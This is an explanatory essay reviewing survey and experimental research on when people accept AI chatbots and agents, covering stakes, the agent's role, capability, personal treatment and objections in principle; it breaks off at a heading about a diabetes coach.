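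People can become more favourable to an AI tool once they have access to it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, gave participants tasks and let some participants use a government AI chatbot. Support for using AI to help citizens find information and solve problems was 63% among participants without access and averaged 75% among those with access. The 75% figure includes people who never used the chatbot, so the difference does not just reflect who chooses to use one.

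The 12-point difference probably depends on the chatbot being reasonably good. In Gartner's survey, only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience (Gibson, 2026, *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*).

The subject of the enquiry also matters. *Do People Trust AI-Powered Chatbots or Human Administrators?* (Aoki, 2019) describes an experiment with 8,000 residents of Japan aged 18 to 79. Participants read about a municipal office that answers residents' enquiries, and Aoki randomly varied the type of enquiry and the benefits the office expected from chatbots. She reasoned that some enquiries need more discretion and compassion than others.

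The results, published in 2020, fit this reasoning. People had less initial trust in a chatbot's answers about support for parents than in its answers about separating waste, and the difference was moderate in size. The setting and the basic job were the same, so they can't explain the difference, but the subjects differed in both stakes and the need for judgement. A resident who puts waste in the wrong bin may find it uncollected, whereas a parent who gets bad advice may go without help. The experiment can't show whether stakes or the need for judgement mattered more.

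Aoki also found that trust rose slightly when the government said it was introducing chatbots to give answers of uniform quality or to respond on time. In the commercial experiments, a discount removed the penalty for using a bot. A stated purpose offers people only a promise instead of money, but a town hall can make that promise at almost no cost.

Estonia is a useful place for a later test because its residents are used to dealing with the state online. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people there in summer 2024. Each participant read one story about someone who asks a government chatbot how to renew a passport, and another about someone who uses one to find medical help and book an appointment. The researchers called the chatbots "virtual assistants" so that opinions about AI would not affect the answers. They randomly varied how much information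 the chatbot requested and whether it explained its answer in plain language.

Neither change detectably affected people's willingness to use the chatbot. At 95% confidence, an explanation raised willingness by no more than about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. However, the analysis controlled for how useful people thought the chatbot was and how much they trusted the technology, so it would miss any effect explanations had by making the chatbot seem more useful.

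The chatbots in these stories also never refused a request. Someone asking when her passport expires hardly needs an explanation, but someone whose application has been rejected needs one to correct or contest the decision. The Estonian result is therefore weak evidence against explaining refusals.

Average willingness was almost identical for the two chatbots, at 3.73 for the passport and 3.72 for the medical appointment, just below the midpoint of 4. This seems to conflict with Aoki's finding that the subject makes a difference. But booking an appointment may require less judgement than advising a parent, and every participant read the passport story first, which may have influenced their answer about the appointment.

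People who considered the chatbot useful or trusted the technology were more willing to use it. The analysis detected no link between trust in the government and willingness to use the chatbot after accounting for these other attitudes. People might therefore use a chatbot that works even if they distrust the office that offers it. These are correlations, though, and people may call a chatbot useful because they already want to use it.

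### A wrong answer about a refund and about a benefit

Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a broken kettle, and a council's chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for help with her rent. Both chatbots are equally polite, but she has different options for dealing with each mistake.

If only about a quarter of customers would give a chatbot another chance, a shop whose chatbot often makes such mistakes should notice people avoiding it, and may lose some customers altogether because they can buy elsewhere. Someone claiming a payment from her council can't go to another council, and the council may even save money when eligible people give up. The suspicion that a chatbot serves the institution could therefore be stronger with councils than with shops, but none of the public-sector experiments tested for it.

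The council's mistake could also do her more harm. With the kettle, she loses the money she paid and has an irritating evening, but without help with the rent, she could fall into debt or lose her home. She is also less likely to discover the council's mistake. She knows the kettle is broken and can look up the shop's returns policy, but the rules on benefits are complicated, and she asked the chatbot because she didn't know them.

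Public bodies commonly have to let people challenge a refusal, while a shop may offer only a complaints form. But if a council's chatbot tells someone they don't qualify, and they believe it and never apply, they have nothing to appeal against. People usually appeal against a formal decision, and the council hasn't made one. The right to appeal therefore protects people who apply despite the chatbot's answer.

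She would therefore benefit more from access to a person at the council than at the shop. In the Johns Hopkins poll, 73% wanted a right to a human in government and 74% in essential services, which doesn't show the public making this distinction, although the poll didn't ask about ordinary shops. Timing would also matter, because a caseworker who answers the phone could correct the mistake the same day, while one who hears only appeals would never deal with her.

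## Stakes: when greater risk lowers support and when it raises it

Higher stakes could make people want an AI agent less or more, depending on what they stand to gain or lose. For example, a wrong answer about help with the rent does more damage than a wrong answer about a kettle, so it is reasonable to be warier of a council's chatbot than of a shop's. But a right answer about the rent is also worth more, which could give people more reason to want the council's chatbot.

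### What "high stakes" can mean

The word "stakes" covers at least four things: the harm if nobody acts, the benefit if the agent succeeds, the harm if it makes a mistake, and whether anyone can reverse that mistake. A fall alarm and an agent that chooses patients' treatment without a doctor are both high-stakes because a life may depend on either, but their mistakes can do very different amounts of harm.

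The numbers in this table are fictional. They describe 100 falls and 100 seriously ill patients, and measure harm and benefit in arbitrary units.

| | Fall alarm | Agent that decides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody acts | 10 per fall | 10 per patient |
| Benefit of each success | 8 | 8 |
| Successes out of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Extra harm from mistakes | 20 in total, from false alarms | 200 in total, 40 for each wrong treatment |
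| Can anyone reverse the mistake? | Yes, a phone call ends a false alarm | Often not |
| Total benefit minus extra harm | 740 | 560 |

If the alarm misses a fall, the parent lies on the floor as long as she would have without it, so the family is no worse off unless they had stopped phoning every evening because they relied on the alarm. But a wrong treatment leaves the patient worse off than no treatment. One more success in every 100 cases is worth 8 units for the alarm but 48 for the treatment agent, because it also avoids 40 units of harm. If doctors could catch and reverse four out of five wrong treatments in time, the harm from mistakes would fall from 200 to 40, and the treatment agent would be nearly as useful as the alarm.

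Who would otherwise do the job also matters. Without a fall alarm, there may be nobody to notice a fall at three in the morning, while a hospital patient usually has a doctor. A doctor who chose correctly for 90 of the 100 patients would score 320, below the agent's 560, but one who chose correctly for 97 would score 656. Someone with a very good doctor can therefore refuse the treatment agent and buy the alarm without being inconsistent. Differences like these may help explain why people in Mathur and colleagues' survey wanted the fall alert more than the distress alert, although both were "high-stakes".

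### Two arguments about the effect of stakes

The argument that high stakes lower support has four premises:

1. The more there is at stake, the more a mistake costs.
2. Any AI makes some mistakes.
3. When a mistake is costly, people want someone who can explain it, take the blame and put it right.
4. People don't think a machine can do this.

If this is correct, the same tool should lose support when its mistakes do more harm, and a human doing the same job should lose less. The drop should be smaller if someone can reverse the mistake or if a person remains answerable for it. The argument fails for the missed fall, which leaves the patient little worse off than having no alarm. The second premise is also true of doctors, so it is a reason to prefer a doctor only if the AI makes more or worse mistakes. The remaining reason is the wish for someone answerable, but a hospital can apologise,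 pay compensation and discipline whoever bought the system, so a patient harmed by an AI may still have someone to hold responsible.

The opposite argument has three:

1. The more there is at stake, the more successful help is worth.
2. When success is worth more, people care more about which option is likeliest to succeed.
3. The AI is likelier to succeed than whatever people would have without it.

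By this argument, support should rise with the stakes when the alternative to the AI is nobody or a person who does worse. The argument fails when a better human is available or when people don't believe the AI's record. Its third premise is true of only some agents, so the argument can't apply to AI in general.

A little arithmetic shows what stakes alone can do. Suppose an AI and a person can each either succeed or fail, and the results are equally good or bad whoever is in charge. The AI's expected advantage is then:

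advantage = (AI's chance of success − person's chance of success) × (benefit of success + harm of failure)

Higher stakes increase the second bracket, which makes an advantage bigger but can't turn it into a disadvantage. Even a very cautious person should choose the option with the better odds, since both options have the same possible outcomes. If people abandon a more accurate AI when the stakes rise, they must either doubt the stated odds or care about something besides the outcome, such as having someone to blame.

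### Choosing the expert with the worse odds

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose between an algorithm with a fixed success rate of 70% and a human expert with a fixed rate of 60%. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average.

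Each student considered one of six services. For the three with serious consequences (driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), 49% chose the expert, compared with 29% for matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would pay more attention to the odds when more depended on the choice.

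However, reading a scan differs from forecasting the weather in other ways besides the stakes. For example, people are used to computer forecasts. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a single task and varied the stakes. It asked 150 students at the same university whether a company should follow a management consultant with a 60% success rate or a computer program with a 70% success rate. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that failure could put it out of business.

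When little depended on the decision, 17% of students chose the consultant, compared with 31% when the company's survival depended on it. This difference corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.4, a small-to-medium effect. With 75 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 27 percentage points (p = 0.056), so the experiment supports the first argument but is not conclusive.

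The difference was larger among the 99 business students, at 12% against 36% (p = 0.008). Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students were more familiar with this kind of decision. But the published counts imply the opposite pattern among the other 51 students, with 30% against 21% choosing the consultant. That reversal could easily be chance in such a small group, but it is also a reason to be careful with the business students' result.

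The stakes were also imaginary. A successful decision earned the student €1 whether or not the company's survival was at stake, so choosing the consultant cost ten cents on average in both versions. Some students may have been happy to pay that to act as they thought a responsible manager would. The experiment took place in spring 2024 and described a "specialized computer program", so students may have pictured something much less capable than current AI.

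### The same interviewer for practice and for a job

*Highly-automated job interviews*, by Langer, König and Papathanasiou, varied the purpose of an interview while keeping the software the same. In the study, 123 people in Germany, mostly students, watched a video in which a friend supposedly answered interview questions. The interviewer was either an animated character run by software or a woman on a video call. Half the participants believed that the friend was practising and would get feedback, while the other half believed that the interviewer would decide whether she reached the next round.

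| Interviewer | Fairness, practice | Fairness, real selection |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| Human | 3.50 | 3.45 |

On this scale from 1 to 5, the automated interviewer seemed about as fair as the human for practice but much less fair for selection. Its rating fell by 0.92 points, a large drop of about one standard deviation, while the human's rating hardly changed. The first argument predicts this pattern.

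This finding is tentative because the researchers tested ten outcomes with only about 30 participants per version. The interaction for fairness had a p-value of 0.0067, just above the 0.005 threshold they used to correct for the number of tests. None of the other interactions met that threshold either. For overall attractiveness, the measure closest to acceptance, the automated interviewer's rating fell from −0.17 to −0.99 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the human's fell from −0.09 to −0.22. That interaction was not significant even before the correction. Concern about privacy barely depended on the stakes.

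The interviewer's role changed along with the stakes. It gave feedback in the practice version and decided the friend's future in the other, so participants may have objected to a machine having the final say rather than to the higher stakes. A study could separate these explanations by having the interviewer make the selection in both versions, for a permanent job in one and an unpaid afternoon of work experience in the other.

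In another vignette study, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's mistake affected someone, for instance by wrongly denying them a job or a loan. According to Filiz and colleagues, the size of the consequences made no difference to how much participants wanted the algorithm improved. But the study measured reactions after a mistake, and people may want a faulty system fixed even when the harm is small.

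### Accuracy or an explanation

When both options are machines, higher stakes seem to make people care slightly more about accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in all. Several of the studies included high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same five uses, such as allocating vaccines, hiring, and choosing which standby passengers get a seat on a flight. The researchers also varied whether the vaccines, jobs or seats were scarce.

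In one experiment, 84 Americans rated how important it was that the AI's decision could be explained in non-technical terms. They rated this higher when the stakes were high (d = 0.33) and when the resource was scarce (d = 0.19). This fits the third premise of the first argument, that people want an explanation when a mistake would have serious consequences.

In further experiments, participants traded explanation against accuracy using a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. They favoured accuracy overall, and more so when the stakes were high, but the effect of stakes was tiny (d = 0.12 when 112 people saw all the versions, and 0.06 when 1,344 people each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity). Both effects remained after the researchers accounted for whether the decision was reversible.

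These results don't conflict with those from the German students, even though the students became more willing to give up accuracy as the stakes rose. The students could choose a human, while Nussberger and colleagues offered only different machines. People may want the most accurate AI available for an important decision and still prefer a person to it, so the two sets of results support different premises.

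These experiments also measured what people demand of an AI, which is different from whether they accept it. Someone who thinks an algorithm should never allocate vaccines can still move the slider towards accuracy, because they would want any algorithm that is used to be accurate.

### Risk grades and reasons for refusing

*Why (not) use AI?* examined ten AI uses, five of them for personal health. The researchers wrote these five to cover different risk levels in the EU's AI Act, revised the descriptions, and checked the risk levels against those GPT-4 assigned. Participants did not rate the risks. Each of the 97 people in this part of the survey said yes or no to both developing and using each of the five, so the published averages can be converted into percentages.

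| Health use | Risk grade | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests healthier alternatives to foods | Low | 90% | 79% |
| Personalised meals and nutrition | Limited or low | 93% | 85% |
| Summarises health information | Limited | 89% | 80% |
| Personalised lifestyle coaching | High or limited | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before a consultation | High | 67% | 62% |

Support for development was an average of five or six percentage points lower with each step up in risk grade, and support for use was five points lower. About two-thirds of participants still wanted the medical adviser developed. Risk may not have caused the difference, because a recipe assistant and a medical adviser do different jobs. The riskiest use may also offer the greatest benefit, which the risk grades don't measure.

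The other 100 participants judged AI versions of five occupations. The researchers graded these uses by the education the human job requires, which is a poor substitute for stakes. An interviewer who decides whether people qualify for government support needs only a high school education, but a mistake could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

Among these occupations, 83% of participants wanted an AI for IT support developed, 52% an AI lawyer and only 38% an AI elementary school teacher. The stakes don't obviously explain this order, since bad legal advice can lead to someone losing their home or freedom. Participants' written explanations help more. The researchers used an AI model to sort them into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs the results of using the AI, and rule-based reasoning, which treats using it as right or wrong in itself. Rule-based reasoning appeared in 30% of the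 answers about the teacher and 22% of those about the lawyer, the two least accepted occupations. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91% of the answers about IT support.

Across all ten uses, support for development was 23 percentage points lower with rule-based reasoning and 16 points higher with cost-benefit reasoning. This is only a correlation, and the two kinds of reasoning overlap. One participant wrote that "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly", which could be a principle or a prediction that children would learn less.

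The size of the risk may hardly matter to someone who objects on principle. One participant wrote of an AI telemarketer that "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral". An unwanted sales call is a nuisance at worst, and making the AI more accurate would not address the objection.

The survey also asked what would change people's minds. For health uses, participants most often mentioned the system's performance (53% of answers). For occupations, they mentioned effects on society (45%) about as often as performance (43%). One participant would turn against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Teachers could lose their jobs even if the AI never made a mistake, so people see more at stake than the harm from errors.

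### Is it the risk or the moral decision?

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether people object to machines making moral decisions in particular. In most of the nine studies, Americans and Canadians read about either a machine or a human in charge of a decision and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable that was. Each study in this table had more than 200 participants.

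| Decision | Machine | Human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

These differences are mostly large. Participants still preferred the human when both made the same decision and the child recovered, so their preference can't be fully explained by an expectation that the machine would do worse. In a separate drone study, a successful strike made both decision-makers more acceptable but did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

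Bigman and Gray deliberately chose difficult dilemmas with serious effects on people's lives, so every decision combined moral content with high stakes. Without a trivial moral decision or a dangerous technical one for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the aversion came from the moral content and how much from the stakes.

The gap was about twice as large for parole as for surgery, although the surgery could kill a child. This is weak evidence that support depends on more than the size of the risk. Parole involves judging remorse and hearing from victims, which people may consider especially unsuitable for a machine. However, the parole study compared a computer with a committee of experts, while the surgery studies compared a computer with a single doctor and also revealed the outcome.

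Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to how people see machines' minds. Participants thought machines were less able to think than humans and hardly able to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the gap. In a direct test of this explanation, a medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions. Participants rated it as somewhat more able to feel, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. People may also find an emotional computer unsettling, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

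Most people chose the machine when they could see that its record was much better than the doctor's. When asked who should decide about the surgery, 7% chose the machine if it and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, and 72% chose it if its rate was 95%. So most people did not treat the ban on machines as absolute, even with a child's life at risk. They would give up a human decision for a large enough improvement in the odds, as the second argument predicts.

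But when other participants rated only the machine or only the doctor, a success rate of 95% made neither detectably more acceptable than one of 75%. They knew that doctors averaged 75%, but apparently they gave this little weight unless they had to choose. A hospital that advertises only its AI's success rate may therefore gain less support than one that shows patients the AI's and doctors' rates side by side.

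People may also distrust the way they think a machine would reason about right and wrong. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to judge an action by the total good and harm it does, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. Someone with this worry might object to an AI deciding which patient gets the last bed but be happy for it to read their scans, even though a mistake in either could be fatal.

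To separate the effect of moral content from that of risk, an experimenter would need at least four decisions. An AI could make two moral decisions, one low-risk (which of two children broke a promise) and one high-risk (which of two patients gets the only donated liver). It could also make two technical decisions, one low-risk (whether a shelf will hold a row of books) and one high-risk (whether a bridge will hold a train). Moral content matters if people object more to the AI making the moral decisions than the technical ones, and the size of the risk matters if they object more to it making the high-risk decisions than the low-risk ones.

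## The agent's role: assisting, advising, deciding and caring

When an automated interviewer goes from giving feedback to deciding who gets a job, both its role and the stakes change. "Role" can mean the kind of task an agent does, how much authority it has over the outcome, or whether it helps or replaces a person. People may care about any of these.

An AI in a school counsellor's office could schedule appointments, advise the counsellor (for example, on how to approach a withdrawn student), or counsel students itself.

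| Job | Task | Authority | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Administration | Books appointments alone | Could replace a secretary |
| Adviser | Counselling | The counsellor decides | Helps the counsellor |
| AI counsellor | Counselling | Decides what to tell the student | Could replace the counsellor |

A parent who accepts only the scheduler probably doesn't want AI involved in counselling at all. If she also accepts the adviser, she doesn't object to using AI in counselling. She may dislike AI having the final say, or she may not want the school to lose its counsellor, but we can't tell which from her answers.

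An AI agent with the authority to act alone often replaces a person, but it doesn't have to. One that talks to students at midnight, when the counselling office is closed, acts alone and replaces nobody. An AI that only gives advice can still eliminate someone's job if it lets one counsellor do the work of two. People who are asked in a survey about "an AI counsellor" have to guess which arrangement is meant.

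### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, tries to explain which tasks people would rather give to AI. In its theory, people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

To test this, the researchers collected 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 situations, and coders rated each one for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task needed. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed little personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person judging an AI was more favourable than about 61% of those judging a human in the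 first case, and less favourable than about 69% in the second.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer or recommend films because they want personal treatment, even though AI does these tasks at least as well as people do. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal treatment, but AI had not been shown to be capable of doing it.

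The theory predicts that people who see a counsellor will prefer AI for scheduling and a human for counselling. But it doesn't account for how much authority the AI has, so it makes the same prediction whether the AI advises the counsellor or replaces her.

The theory also roughly fits the home and hospital survey by Mathur and colleagues. The most popular service was the fall alert, which needs constant attention but little knowledge of anyone's personality. The least popular was the agent that suggests breaks from work, which would need to understand a person's job and habits to give good advice. This is weak support, because it is easy to explain the order of four services once you know it.

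People can disagree about whether a task is personal. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal, while the applicants consider it very personal. Even scheduling may seem personal to a student who has to type the reason for her visit, though a secretary may think of it as filling gaps in a calendar.

This is a problem for the meta-analysis because the ratings came from coders rather than the original studies' participants. Those studies date from 2000 to 2022, so a participant may have imagined a much cruder machine than the coder did. The coders may also have rated AI as less capable at tasks where they disliked the idea of using it, which would make the theory fit better than it should. The 163 studies include Bigman and Gray's work on moral decisions and the original research on uniqueness neglect, so the meta-analysis is not independent confirmation of either.

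The need for personal treatment might also stop counting against AI. Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people see AI as impersonal and feel it cannot grasp their own situation. That fairly described most software in these studies, but a chatbot that remembers a student's last twenty conversations may seem more personal than a counsellor who sees her once a term.

### Where the theory fits less well

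The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports results with the situations split at the median rating for capability and for personal treatment. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred AI in only one of the four groups, as the theory predicts. But when AI was less capable, they disliked it more for impersonal tasks than for personal ones. The opposite would be true if a need for personal treatment always put people off AI. A few extreme results may explain much of this difference, because the corresponding figures were −0.47 and −0.36 without eight outliers. Personal treatment seems to matter mainly when AI is already good at the task.

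The effects also vary widely around the average of 0.20. The researchers estimate that 80% of comparable studies would have a true effect between −0.26 and 0.66. If the effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer the human in more than a quarter of studies where the theory predicts a preference for AI.

Qin and colleagues found no support for a simpler theory, that people want AI for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones. Thirteen coders rated all 93 situations from 1 to 6 for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. When the researchers used these ratings in place of their own two, neither predicted when people would prefer AI, separately or together. For tasks with a lot of logic and little emotion, where people should prefer AI under this theory, they leaned slightly towards the human (d = −0.17), though this could be due to chance.

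Whether a task was emotional also made little difference once the researchers took capability into account. When AI was more capable, d was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither differed detectably from zero. When AI was less capable, d was −0.50 for emotional tasks and −0.53 for unemotional ones.

Most of the 163 studies dealt with decisions, forecasts, advice and services, so they provide little evidence about whether people would be happy with an AI therapist or another agent whose main job is to look after someone. Findings about emotional decisions may not apply to these agents, because a decision can involve strong emotions without involving care. A parole hearing is emotional, for example, but the board isn't expected to comfort the prisoner.

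### Giving advice and taking action

Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, with about 119,000 participants, in their meta-analysis *From Tools to Agents*. They found that people were slightly less favourable to AI than to humans overall (d = −0.15). To examine authority, they classified each AI as advisory if it gave advice that people could ignore, or performative if it acted with little or no human intervention.

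AI's disadvantage was 0.335 standard deviations larger when it acted than when it advised, after the researchers accounted for 21 other features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study. They convert this into the statement that people are 9.36% more likely to accept advisory AI. The conversion uses the chance that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other:

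chance = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For d = 0.335, the chance is about 59.4%, or 9.4 percentage points above the 50% expected if the role made no difference. This difference does not mean that 9% more people would use an advisory AI.

Each effect size compares an AI with a human doing the same job, so the result shows that people mind AI more when it acts than when it advises. But studies of AI that acts often involve different tasks from studies of AI that advises, and these tasks may differ in ways that the researchers did not code. The German hospital experiment avoided this problem by keeping the task constant. It also found less support for an AI that decides alone, but the effect was smaller (d of about 0.2).

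Li and colleagues suggest that an AI that acts rather than advises makes users feel less in control and less competent. This explanation fits the counsellor better than the student. An AI that takes over the conversation takes control away from the counsellor, but the student was not in control to begin with. She may prefer an advisory AI because she still gets to talk to a person.

How much users took part in the AI's work made no detectable difference (0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.23). Li and colleagues measured the involvement of users, who might supply information or adjust the system. They did not measure supervision by a professional, so the result does not contradict the polls in which people want staff to check an AI's decisions. For example, a patient who answers thirty questions from a symptom checker is heavily involved, even if no doctor looks at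 the result. Involvement also gives people both more control and more work, and the effects of these could cancel out.

People were 0.28 standard deviations more favourable to general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, than to AI built for one field. This is surprising, because people with a serious problem usually look for a specialist. But without accounting for the other features, the difference was only 0.06 and could have been due to chance. The result is therefore too fragile to show that students would rather confide in a general chatbot than in one designed for counselling.

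People also favour AI more for checking whether someone has followed a moral rule than for making a moral decision. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered one role or the other. Their preference for AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a Cohen's d of about 0.34. So parents might let an AI check whether counsellors have reported suspected abuse as required, but not decide whether to report a particular family.

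When participants explained their answers, 35% of those who considered checking mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered deciding. Customers in the service-bot experiments were more suspicious and tended to think the company had automated the service for its own benefit. Someone can consider a machine impartial and still distrust the company using it, so the two views are compatible.

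### Helping workers and replacing them

The strongest evidence that people distinguish between help and replacement comes from Friis and Riley's survey of American adults, which asked whether AI should assist workers in an occupation and whether it should fully automate their core tasks. With current AI, a majority supported automation in 30% of the 940 occupations. Support for assistance was 94%, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's reprint of a Harvard article.

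The article presents the 94% as a share of respondents, whereas the 30% is a share of occupations. The figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most people seem happy for a counsellor to use AI, even if they would not want it to replace her.

Full automation gives the AI more authority and removes the worker, so the survey cannot show which change people dislike. A researcher could separate the two effects by describing two schools where an AI counsels students alone. One school would keep its human counsellor for students who prefer her, and the other would dismiss her. The AI would have the same authority over its own conversations at both schools.

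Trust follows a similar pattern. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing over tasks in work and everyday life, average trust was about the same for human workers (3.41) and teams of humans and AI (3.43), but lower for AI agents alone (3.02). People who trusted the AI agent more also wanted more automation, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust.

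Some of the resistance to replacement may come from fear of unemployment. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and Lu told MIT that people who worry about AI taking their job are less likely to embrace it. This explanation is plausible, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways, and we can't tell from the comparison which individuals feared for their jobs. The American survey can't settle the question either, because respondents were not asked about automating their own occupation.

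### Objections to performance and objections in principle

Support for automation rose to 58% of occupations when people imagined a better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude from this that most resistance is about performance (the AI's accuracy, reliability, speed or cost) and should fade as AI improves. An objection in principle remains however well the AI performs.

A father might oppose an AI counsellor because it could miss signs of abuse. If it missed fewer signs than human counsellors do, he would have good reason to change his mind. But if he opposes it because he thinks a distressed child should be able to talk to another human being, a better detection rate would not address his objection.

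*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the "moral repugnance" scale that the researchers used to measure objections in principle. Each participant judged ten randomly chosen occupations, using their official titles and descriptions, and answered seven questions about each. One item was about keeping machines out of the job however capable AI gets, and another was about feeling betrayed on finding out that the job involved AI. An occupation's average score could range from 1 to 7, and the researchers classed using AI in it as morally repugnant only if the score's whole 95% confidence interval was above the midpoint of 4.

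About 12% of occupations met this standard, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. A larger group, about 42%, lacked majority support for automation even with the imagined AI. Automating many of these was not clearly repugnant, so a lack of support does not always mean that people object in principle. People hesitated to automate the work of bakers and nuclear reactor operators, among others, and practical concerns could explain both.

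These overall percentages are more reliable than the results for individual jobs. The participants gave 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, or about 25 per occupation. If half of Americans supported automating a job, a random sample of 25 would often show anything from 30% to 70% in favour. Small samples also produce wide confidence intervals, so some jobs may have missed the standard for repugnance only because too few people rated them.

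Another weakness of the scale is that its questions partly build in the link between repugnance and refusal. Someone who agrees that a job should remain off limits however advanced AI becomes has more or less refused the imagined AI already. A different problem is that the statement about betrayal mentions AI being used in the job, not taking it over. A patient could feel betrayed to learn that her therapist secretly used AI to draft replies, and still not mind if it booked her appointments.

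### Occupations and the tasks within them

The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists school psychologists and fraud examiners among the jobs in a "moral friction zone", where AI is becoming capable but people reject it. Yet according to MIT, people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud, because it is faster than humans and the task is impersonal.

These findings may differ because one is about an occupation and the other about a task. Someone can want AI to pick out suspicious payments and still want a person to question the employee who made them. A school psychologist's work includes scoring tests, writing reports and talking to children. A parent who would not want AI to replace the psychologist might be happy for it to score the tests.

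Downes and colleagues found that people draw such lines in their own work. They asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they used generative AI for, and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because that "wouldn't be my contribution". A marketing professional would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create an entire show poster. In both cases, the acceptable and unacceptable tasks are part of the same job and require similar abilities from the AI.

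People find some uses of AI unacceptable partly for reasons that have little to do with performance. Eriksson and colleagues found that perceptions of risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across their 100 uses of AI, and each of the five improved the prediction. Better technology could reduce the risk and increase the benefit, but it would not necessarily make an AI priest seem more natural. A chatbot that expresses sympathy more convincingly could even seem more dishonest. However, these are correlations, and people who already dislike a use may be more likely to call it unnatural.

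### Is imagining a better AI a fair test?

When people reject an AI even after a researcher tells them that it is better, they may not believe the researcher. Someone who has had bad experiences with chatbots may be unable to imagine one that is better than a therapist, and may answer with today's chatbots in mind. Her objection would then be to the AI's expected performance rather than to AI in principle.

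For some jobs, it is also unclear what "better" means. Cars are faster than sprinters but haven't replaced them, because spectators want to see what a human body can do, which a machine can't show them. Similarly, if people go to a priest partly for the company of someone who will also die, an AI that gives better sermons is not better at the priest's job. People can refuse the AI for that reason without thinking it would be wrong to use it.

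The test could also exaggerate how many objections are about performance. Participants judged current AI first and then a superior one, which may have encouraged them to raise their answers to seem consistent. The researchers changed quality and price together, so some people may have been persuaded by the lower price rather than the better quality, while others may have taken the low price as a sign that workers would lose their jobs.

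People's predictions about themselves are not very reliable either. Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose using AI, but most opponents said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Yet in Bigman and Gray's experiment on a child's surgery, most people chose the machine when they could see that its success rate was much higher than the doctor's.

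That experiment gave participants a specific number and a clear definition of success. In a similar test for an AI therapist, researchers could tell people how many patients recovered with the AI and how many with human therapists, and vary the size of the gap. They could also vary the alternative to the AI, since someone who would otherwise wait six months may be more willing to accept an AI therapist that is available tonight. People who refused the AI however large its advantage would probably be objecting in principle. Those who accepted it under some conditions might still hold a principle but weigh it against other things.

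Riley cautions in SUFE's article that it is easy to support automation hypothetically, but that people may be less comfortable when it happens. Conversely, parents who reject an AI childcare worker in a survey may be more comfortable with one that has helped their neighbours for a year.

### Laura, the diabetes coach

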